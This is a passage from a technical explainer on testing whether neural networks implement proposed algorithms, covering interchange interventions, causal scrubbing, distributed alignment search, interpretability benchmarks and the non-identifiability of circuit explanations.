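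An intermediate score has several possible explanations. The variable may be spread over more locations than the researcher swapped, or the network may follow the algorithm only on some inputs. If it does so on 80% of inputs, and a swap works only when both base and source are among them, the IIA is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. But the IIA could also be 64% because swaps fail with no pattern, in which case there may be no sizeable group of inputs on which the algorithm correctly describes the network.

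Geiger, Lu and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap works in both directions, instead of reporting an average. They looked for this set because the algorithm exactly describes the network on it. With 1,000 examples, the first case would give a set of about 800. If 64% of swaps succeeded at random, the largest set would have only about a dozen examples.

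### A test on natural language inference

Their main experiment used Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), a set of artificial sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The researchers used the hardest version, whose training set contains just enough information to determine the answers to the test set. A fine-tuned BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, got 46.3%.

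The proposed algorithm works up a tree, comparing matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. Suppose the base pair is "some baker eats some stale bread" and "some baker eats some bread". The first object phrase is more specific than the second, so the first sentence entails the second. If the source pair has the more general phrase first, swapping in the relation between its object phrases should change the answer to "neither", because a baker who eats bread might not eat stale bread.

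Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested each phrase relation separately. They took 1,000 examples and ran all one million ordered pairs at each candidate location in BERT. For almost every relation, they found a location where the algorithm exactly described BERT on a substantial subset of the examples. The best location for the object phrases was in the fourth layer, above the first sentence's object adjective. The subsets for the BiLSTM were much smaller. The researchers conclude that BERT partly carries out the tree algorithm and that the weaker baseline models do not.

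However, BERT's training data included both sentence labels and pairs of phrases from each example, labelled with the relations that the algorithm computes. When the researchers removed these pairs, test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that BERT uses the relations it learned to label, but weaker evidence that a network would learn this algorithm from sentence labels alone.

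Testing one variable at a time can also miss differences between a network and a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network has five units that each copy an input of 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if at least three of them are 1. A researcher proposes an algorithm that requires only two units to be 1. After any single swap, either at most one or at least four units are 1, so the algorithm and the network always agree. But if the researcher swaps two units from a source of 1 into a base of 0, the algorithm outputs 1 and the network outputs 0. In a comparison of methods on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Erik and co-authors give another five-node example and conclude that tests should allow several swaps at once.

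Even with several swaps, IIA compares only final outputs. If a network's output never varies, any algorithm with the same constant output scores 100%, whatever steps it contains. In less extreme cases, IIA can still fail to detect an invented step that doesn't affect the algorithm's answer.

### Training a network to pass the test

A researcher who tests the wrong locations may miss an algorithm that is there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out. Interchange intervention training avoids the search. The researcher chooses the locations first and trains the network until its output after each swap matches the algorithm's. The training loss is

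Σ_b Σ_s Loss(H(b; V ← s), N(b; L ← s)).

The swapped activation comes from the source run, so the training procedure adjusts the weights below that location twice, once for the base and once for the source. If the loss reaches zero, the algorithm with that one intermediate variable is an abstraction of the network. In the "both inputs are 1" example, one update raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100%.

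Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a task with four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images left out some digits in some positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, but the test images included them.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Extra images made by swapping quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
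| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, but without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row suggests that causal structure alone did not produce the improvement. Swaps between positions can move the activations for a 2 into the top right quarter, where no training image has one. The swaps therefore provide information about the missing cases, much as the extra images do.

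On MQNLI, BERT reached nearly 100% in both accuracy and IIA when trained with swaps at layer 6 or later. When trained on extra sentence pairs instead, it answered perfectly but had a very low IIA at the chosen location. In a third task, in which a model turns commands into movements on a grid, training with swaps helped much less with unfamiliar directions. It raised accuracy from 0% to 0.3%, and to 14.7% when the model also learned to predict the intermediate variables.

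*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to predict glucose in patients with type 1 diabetes, and notes that results can depend on the choice of location. This kind of training produces a network with a known structure, but it doesn't reveal which algorithm an existing network learned.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a related test at about the same time. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wanted to quantify how well an interpretation explains a behaviour. Their test is based on the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations a researcher can replace without changing what the network does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes applying the test to a small language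 model and to a model that checks whether brackets are balanced.

One hypothesis is that the adding network uses A for the partial sum and C for the third digit, and does not use B. On the base input (1, 2, 3), a researcher may replace A with its value on (0, 3, 8), whose first two digits also add to 3. C may come from any input whose third digit is 3, and B from any input. If Y = A + C, the output is still 6. If Y = B, the output depends on the randomly chosen input that supplied B, and the hypothesis fails.

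In an interchange intervention test, the researcher changes a variable in the algorithm and checks that swapping the corresponding activations changes the network's output in the same way. In causal scrubbing, the researcher uses the algorithm only to select source inputs whose activations can replace the originals without changing the algorithm's variables, then checks that the network's behaviour stays the same.

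Causal scrubbing also treats each path through the network separately. If B affects D both directly and through C, an ordinary run sends the same value of B along both paths. Causal scrubbing gives each path its own copy of B, and the copies can be computed from different inputs. The test can therefore mix more inputs than ordinary swaps can, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, and the running time grows with it.

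The comparison by Erik and co-authors includes cases where the two tests disagree and others where both differ from the full definition of abstraction.

| Proposed explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Every variable just keeps a full record of its inputs | Reject | Accept |
| Errors on individual inputs cancel in the average | Reject | Accept |
| It fails only when activations from more inputs mix than ordinary swaps allow | Can accept | Can reject |
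| It includes an invented step that never affects the output | Accept | Accept |
| It omits one of two identical mechanisms whose results the network averages | Reject | Reject |

The first explanation passes causal scrubbing because every replacement would alter the record, so the researcher can't replace anything. The second passes because causal scrubbing compares average outputs. If two inputs ordinarily give 0 and 2 but give 2 and 0 after scrubbing, the average is 1 both times. A researcher could easily choose a metric that compares the outputs for each input instead.

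Passing both tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but a stricter standard is not always better. Erik and co-authors point out that it may require an explanation to include more of the network, and that nobody knows how much it helps explanations hold on unfamiliar inputs.

### Other methods as cases of abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* expresses these methods and many others in one framework. In mediation analysis, the proposed description is the chain X → M → Y, which is exact only if the mediator M carries the input's whole effect. To check this, a researcher drops all other variables and writes the output as a function f(X, M). When the input changes from x to x′, the total effect and the natural indirect effect are equal exactly when

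f(x, M(x′)) = f(x′, M(x′)).

Once M has its value for x′, the output is the same whether the input is x or x′. The chain is exact if this holds for every pair of inputs.

In the adding network with Y = A + C, let x = (1, 2, 3) and x′ = (4, 5, 6). If M is A alone, the two sides are 12 and 15, so the model still needs a direct arrow from X to Y. If M is A and C together, both sides are 15 and the chain fits. This fit doesn't depend on knowing that A holds a sum, because M keeps all the original numbers. To claim that A computes a partial sum, the researcher has to add a variable for that sum and test it.

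Most components of a language model carry only part of the input's effect on the output, so a causal chain from input to component to output is false for them. Adding a direct arrow from input to output makes the causal model always correct, but only because it allows any division between direct and indirect effects. The indirect effect is a measurement within that causal model, and its size does not test any algorithm.

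The framework describes other methods as follows.

| Method | High-level description | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | A swap whose replacement value comes from another swap | What information travels along the path |
| Concept erasure, which removes information about a concept | The input and an on/off switch determine the output | How the network uses the concept |
| Circuit ablation | The switch cuts the connections outside the circuit | What each part of the circuit computes |
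| Causal scrubbing | The switch turns the replacements on | Whether the proposed variables respond correctly when they change |
| Sparse autoencoder | The activations in new coordinates | Which of the algorithm's variables, if any, each feature matches |

A sparse autoencoder fits exactly only if it reconstructs the activations perfectly, which never happens in practice, so it gives an approximate translation.

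This common language makes it easier to see when two papers with different terminology ran the same experiment, or when two papers on "patching" ran different ones. It also lets researchers compare scores by stating which interventions they used and how they measured error. But redescribing an ablation as an abstraction adds no evidence, because the model with a switch only restates the result of the ablation and has no variable for the concept itself. Mueller and colleagues had proposed a different unification in 2024, based on mediation analysis. Both accounts describe the same experiments, so the choice depends mainly on whether a researcher wants to compare types of components or test algorithms.

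### How far to trust the measurement

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample and often report no margin of error. With 1,000 random swaps, a standard bound puts the true value within about 4.3 percentage points of the estimate at 95% confidence. The bound holds only if the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they come in, stop when the score seems good enough, or concentrate on inputs where they expect failures.

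In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee adapts statistical methods to give intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version is wide, at about 9.5 points either side of the estimate after 1,000 swaps. A second version narrows faster when the results vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments. A researcher can also test likely failures more often than other swaps, then give those results less weight so that the average still applies to the original range of swaps.

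Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept the 256 hidden units, out of 512, whose activations varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, this version agreed with the full network 99% of the time, and 64 swaps were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. A figure such as "99% fidelity" therefore means little unless the kind of swap is also reported.

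Asiaee also measured how much of GPT-2 small's performance on the IOI task returns when selected heads are restored in a corrupted prompt. Restoring three name movers recovered 96.4%, and restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Statistics can show that both figures are reliable, but not that either circuit is the right explanation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses different statistical tests to check whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts.

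To test whether a metric can recognise a wrong explanation, researchers need systems whose correct explanation they already know. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, including gas particles and the gas laws, logic circuits, a processor described at the level of both transistors and instructions, and a transformer compiled from a known program. The study paired each correct explanation with deliberately broken ones and tried more than thirty metrics. Metrics based on interventions best distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones, while measures of predictive fit or shared information were unreliable.

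The researchers' hardest tests were six small experiments, each with a different subtle flaw. IIA detected only two of the flaws, while their own metric, Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), detected all six. CAE measures the size of each disagreement, covers several interventions at once, and includes changes to the parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation. Without those changes, CAE missed two flaws.

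Suppose the adding network had a fourth unit D that is 0 on every tested input, and Y = A + C + D. All the usual swaps would succeed because they never change D. Setting D to a random value would show that it can affect the output. This doesn't matter if the claim about the algorithm covers only the tested inputs, but it may count against a broader claim.

For most of the systems, 30 interventions were enough to distinguish a broken explanation from a correct one with CAE. Rare errors require more interventions to find. If an algorithm is wrong on one swap in a hundred, a researcher needs about 300 random swaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

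CAE is harder to use on a trained language model than on these systems. In one version, the researcher needs an explicit translation between high-level variables and activations, to find activations for any chosen value of a variable. Méloux and colleagues wrote those translations by hand for systems they already understood. They also warn that CAE evaluates whatever translation the researcher supplies, so a sufficiently complicated one could make a poor explanation pass.

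## Learning where a variable is encoded

Researchers who swap activations to test whether a network implements an algorithm need a location for each of the algorithm's variables. Swapping the whole activation vector at one layer and token usually changes several variables at once. Trained networks rarely give each variable its own group of neurons, so swapping a smaller group rarely isolates one variable either. In 1986, Paul Smolensky and others described distributed codes, in which variables share overlapping groups of neurons.

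### Rotating the activations

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8.

The proposed algorithm stores x₁ in V₁ and x₂ in V₂, and outputs "true" if both are 1. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Replacing V₁ with its source value makes both variables 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, the hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing h₁ with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

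The weights of this network rotate the input by 20°, so h₁ holds mostly x₁ but also some of x₂. Rotating the hidden units back by 20° gives new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂.

The base is now (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), as in the input. Replacing y₁ with its source value gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives hidden units of (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

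The network and the algorithm agree on 30 of the 32 possible swaps of a single variable when the researcher swaps neurons, and on all 32 after the 20° correction. They agree on 26 after a 25° rotation in the wrong direction.

The same operation works for any number of neurons. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. These columns span a subspace, and Rᵀh gives the coordinates of an activation h within it. For base and source activations h_b and h_s, the rotated swap is

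h_new = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

This replaces the base's k coordinates with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. In the example, R is the single column (0.94, 0.34) and the coordinate changes from 0 to 1, so h_new = (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28).

A rotated swap can isolate a variable only if the variable has a linear subspace to itself. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts in this way. In its narrow form, each concept has a single direction. Some models represent the days of the week as a two-dimensional circle, which contradicts the narrow form but not the broader one. Other encodings fit neither form, such as the one in the earlier equality circuit, where B₂ is 1 only if D₁ and D₂ are equal.

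### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a subspace size k for the variable, and start with a random rotation.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activations.
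3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back, and finish the run on the base.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap.
6. Adjust the rotation to reduce the difference, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

The loss is

Σ_b Σ_s CE(H(b; V ← s), N(b; R ← s)),

where H(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output, as before, and N(b; R ← s) is the network's output after the rotated swap. The cross-entropy CE is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) itself could not guide the search, because it only counts right and wrong answers, and a slight rotation usually leaves the count unchanged.

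DAS trains only the rotation and leaves the network's weights fixed, unlike interchange intervention training. If the algorithm has several variables, DAS assigns each its own coordinates in the same rotated space.

### The first results

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the hierarchical equality task. They trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly on unseen objects. For comparison, they ran a brute-force search over groups of adjacent neurons, and tested the alignment with individual neurons that was closest to the learned rotation. The table gives the best IIA in the first layer; chance is about 0.5.

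| Algorithm's intermediate variables | DAS | Brute-force neuron search | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A researcher who tested only neurons would have rejected an algorithm that fits perfectly after a rotation. In the last row, DAS could not make the network fit every algorithm that solves the task, which is also reassuring. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the swaps used to train the rotation, so they are weak evidence of the fit on new inputs.

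In a second experiment, DAS found a perfect match in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. The algorithm's variables were the presence of a negation and whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". The closest match to individual neurons scored only 0.51. (The paper prints identical brute-force figures for both tasks, probably by mistake.)

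Geiger and colleagues then split the subspace for entailment into two smaller ones, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had therefore stored the two words separately within that subspace, and swapping both changed the relation between them. A perfect score for a relation thus does not by itself show that the network has already computed the relation at that location. In the equality network, by contrast, when they looked for the first object's identity inside the subspace for "the first pair matches", the IIA reached only 0.51.

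They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform no better than chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because DAS had far more random structure to search for directions that happened to change the output in the right way. This is a concern for language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

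### Boundless DAS and a price comparison in Alpaca

In DAS, the researcher has to choose k. An activation with 1,024 dimensions allows 1,024 choices, each of which needs its own training run. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns where each variable's coordinates begin and end. During training, the method swaps coordinate i only partly, by the fraction

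mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, b₁ and b₂ are the boundaries, and β is a temperature that falls during training. With boundaries of 0 and 10 and β = 1, the method swaps 88% of coordinate 8 and 12% of coordinate 12. At β = 0.1, it swaps almost all of coordinate 8 and almost none of coordinate 12. The soft boundaries let gradient descent adjust the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

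Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say "yes" only if an amount of money lay between two given limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

| Algorithm's intermediate variable(s) | IIA with a random rotation | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|
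| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the limits | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The two limits as a single interval | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

They conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against the limits and stores the results as yes-or-no values. The first two algorithms are compatible because the first leaves the check against the upper limit to the final step. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

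Reviewers of the paper asked whether IIA was well calibrated, so Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a model of the same size with random weights. The best IIA was 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). They also found a subspace that shifted the probability towards "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no".

The two models differed most clearly in whether the rotation still worked under new conditions. In the random model, the IIA fell to 0 in every one of these tests. In Alpaca, a rotation learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 0.95 when tested with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.83 when the researchers put unrelated text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The match held to some extent even on questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, where the IIA was 0.71.

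Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. The network may encode the variable non-linearly, or the researcher may not have thought of the right algorithm.

### Comparing methods on shared benchmarks

A subspace can encode more than the variable a researcher wanted. If we replace the value of the "continent" subspace in a prompt about Paris with its value from a prompt about Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that Parisians speak French. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests this requirement on thousands of cities, verbs, occupations and other entities. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source entity's value, and the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two.

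The results below are for Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Learned selection of neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

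An intervention with no effect would score 50% on questions the model answers correctly, because its Cause score would be 0% and its Iso score 100%, so even the best result is a modest success. Multi-task DAS does better than ordinary DAS because its loss also penalises changes to other attributes.

Huang and colleagues could not separate some attributes with any of the five supervised methods. Changing a city's country also changed its language, and latitude and longitude changed together, but language could be separated from continent. Since the methods have different training objectives, the difficulty probably comes from how the model stores these attributes.

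*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. DAS was again the best at locating causal variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison covers only variables that a researcher has already specified, and DAS has the advantage of training on examples of the swaps that the benchmark tests. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark. The extra flexibility of these methods raises a problem that a later section discusses.

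Boundless DAS still requires a search over token positions. HyperDAS (Sun et al., 2025) trains a second network to choose both the positions and the subspace for a given concept. It achieved the best results on RAVEL at the time, using Llama3-8B. Because the search is so powerful, the second network might add information to the model instead of finding what is already there. Sun and colleagues took steps to limit this risk.

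### Adding months in Llama

Llama-3.1-8B can usually answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model uses ordinary addition, although it represents months around a circle and might have moved six steps around it instead. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

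They used DAS to find where the model does the calculation. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with more than 95% accuracy. For example, swapping October from another prompt into "two months after April" made the model answer December. After that MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the IIA for the answer reached 100%. The subspaces for months had only eight dimensions. DAS gave much the same results for weekdays, hours and plain addition, although they trained it separately on each task.

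These scores locate the calculation but do not show what kind of addition it is, because both kinds give February. The researchers therefore swapped activations between tasks. When they moved the result of "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 rather than 2. It also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where it oddly added 100 and answered, for example, 114. When the researchers moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February about as often as its normal accuracy would allow.

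This account also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. For month questions that the model answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of swaps into addition prompts still produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. The model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The researchers then used the learned subspaces to find 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero reduced it only to 86%. Different groups of these 28 neurons track the sum's remainder after division by different numbers, including 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they did not work out how it converts a sum to a month.

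### A carry that could not be moved

In written addition, 47 + 25 gives 12 in the units column, so we write 2 and carry 1 to the tens. An intervention that changes the carry to 0 should change the answer from 72 to 62. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for a subspace where intervening has this effect in two training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an early stage trained on example answers and the finished model.

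Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems, chosen so that changing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 held-out pairs, the intervention produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the early stage and eight pairs (12.5%) in the finished model. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, so the small effect was not due to having too few dimensions. In the early stage, more than a third of the interventions also changed digits that should have stayed the same.

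Replacing whole activations for eight tokens at a later layer never produced the complete predicted answer either. None of the interventions reliably controlled the incoming carry, although a linear probe could predict it from the last token of the prompt with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

Dalton lists several possible explanations. The carry might be spread over more tokens or layers than the experiment covered, the model might encode it non-linearly, or the rotation might not have trained successfully. The model also might not use carries at all. Llama has neurons that track remainders for several periods, so a language model can add by a method quite unlike the one taught in school. A low IIA is evidence against the claim that the model implements a particular algorithm at a particular location, but a researcher needs further tests to find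 which part of that claim is wrong.

### Combining algorithms

Many IIA scores fall between success and failure, often because a network uses different methods for different inputs. When adding three numbers, for example, it might begin by adding the first two on some inputs and the last two on others, so neither algorithm would fit all inputs. In 2025, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger proposed combining several simple causal models, each applied to the inputs it explains best. Requiring a higher IIA usually reduces the number of inputs the combined model covers.

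Several mechanisms can also compete on the same input. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies texts that refer to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", after which the model must supply the technician's pronoun again. The correct answer is "they", but a model that repeats the latest pronoun will output "she", and one that follows the stereotype for technicians will output "he".

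Boundless DAS, applied to six models, found a subspace for each mechanism, with a best IIA between 0.60 and 1.00. The subspaces were not all distinct, since the rotations learned for the correct pronoun and for the stereotype behaved similarly on other test sets. The rotation learned for the latest pronoun behaved differently.

The researchers then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each pronoun a score:

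score(a) = w_G · 1[a = g] + w_R(r) · 1[a = r] + w_S(s) · 1[a = s].

Here g, r and s are the pronouns favoured by the context, recency and the stereotype. Each bracket is 1 if a is that pronoun and 0 otherwise, and the weights are learned. If the weights for "they", "she" and "he" were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the predicted probabilities would be 19%, 31% and 51%.

Trinley and colleagues say that the combination explains 91–99.5% of the behaviour of ten models. This figure measures how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are, not the share of answers predicted correctly. The measure is lenient, since the stereotype alone scores between 87% and 99%. Removing the mechanism for the correct pronoun made little difference in most models and sometimes improved the fit. The researchers fitted the combined formula to the results of swapping whole activations, without a rotation, so it does not test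 the learned subspaces.

### Finding the inputs that an algorithm explains

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the pattern of failed swaps to improve an algorithm. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for similar groups in 2021 but required every pair to be connected. Li and colleagues also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which tests whether the division holds beyond the original sample.

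They demonstrate the method on a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute

o₅ = (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃,

where o₁, o₂ and o₃ are comparisons between words in the prompt, each true half of the time. They began with a deliberately incomplete algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, o₅. At one location in layer 7, DAS matched this variable with an IIA of about 0.78. That is well above chance, and a researcher might have taken it for a noisy copy of the answer.

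The division into groups gave a better explanation. Let o₄ stand for "o₁ AND o₂", which was always false in one group and always true in the other. Swaps within each group nearly always worked, but swaps between the groups often failed, as we would expect if the location holds only o₃.

This explanation implies an expected IIA of about 0.81, close to the measured value. If a swap moves only o₃, the network computes the base's o₄ OR the source's o₃, while the incomplete algorithm predicts the source's whole answer. The two agree whenever the source's o₃ is true, which happens half of the time. When it is false, they agree only if the base and source have the same o₄. If the three comparisons are independent, o₄ is true a quarter of the time, so the base and source have the same o₄ with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81.

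After adding o₄ to the algorithm, the researchers found a location in layer 7 that matched it almost perfectly. A weaker match in layer 5 divided the inputs again, this time by o₁. Repeating the procedure recovered the whole calculation and showed that the network does not use the equivalent formula (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃).

The same method can show that a learned subspace captures very little. In Llama-3.1-8B, multi-task DAS found a subspace for a city's language that had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. Li and colleagues found groups made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, in which about 98% of swaps succeeded. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. The groups in the logic task are better evidence because they contain inputs with different answers,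 so swaps within them have to change the output correctly.

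## Why several algorithms can fit one network

Li and colleagues could rule out an equivalent formula for their network by swapping activations, but in other cases several algorithms can pass the same test. One algorithm can also pass at several locations, even when researchers match variables directly to neurons without learning a rotation.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one.

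### Counting the explanations of a small network

Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation consists of a set of logic gates and a match between those gates and parts of the network. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they did the following:

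1. List every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output.
2. Run each one alone, with the rest of the network deleted, and keep those that compute XOR perfectly.
3. For each unit in these circuits, list every logic gate that is consistent with its activations.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Its algorithm-first search started from a formula for XOR, tried every match between the formula's intermediate gates and groups of units, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The search covered only two formulas but found 159 matches, including some for each.

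Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this standard, most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible with each other.

Some of these differences are trivial. The count includes circuits that are not minimal, so a circuit and the same circuit with a useless extra connection count as two. Other explanations differ only in which value is labelled 0 and which 1. For a second XOR network, four of the 56 tested formulas fit. Two of them are (A OR B) AND NOT(A AND B) and NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B)). Both use the same units, and exchanging the labels 0 and 1 at those units turns one formula into the other. The circuit-first search could also undercount, because it assigned each gate to a single unit and so missed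 any gate spread over several.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers were widened from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the decrease stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

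### Two matches that cannot both be right

A network with three hidden units is enough to show how incompatible matches can both reach 100%:

a = A OR B, b = A OR B, c = A + B, and the output is 1 if a + b − c > 0.5.

The sum a + b − c is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so the network computes XOR. The proposed algorithm has two variables, V = A OR B and W = NOT(A AND B), and outputs V AND W. We can match W to c, with W equal to 1 unless c is 2. We can match V to either a or b. With either choice, the network and the algorithm agree on every swap of a single variable.

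They stop agreeing when we swap both variables at once. In the table, the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0).

| Units taken from the source | a + b − c | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b and c | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Joint swaps therefore rule out both single-unit matches. Matching V to a and b together passes every swap, including the joint ones. In the second XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, "A OR B" can also be matched to either of two units in the first hidden layer. Méloux and colleagues define IIA for one variable at a time, so joint swaps would probably rule out some of their matches.

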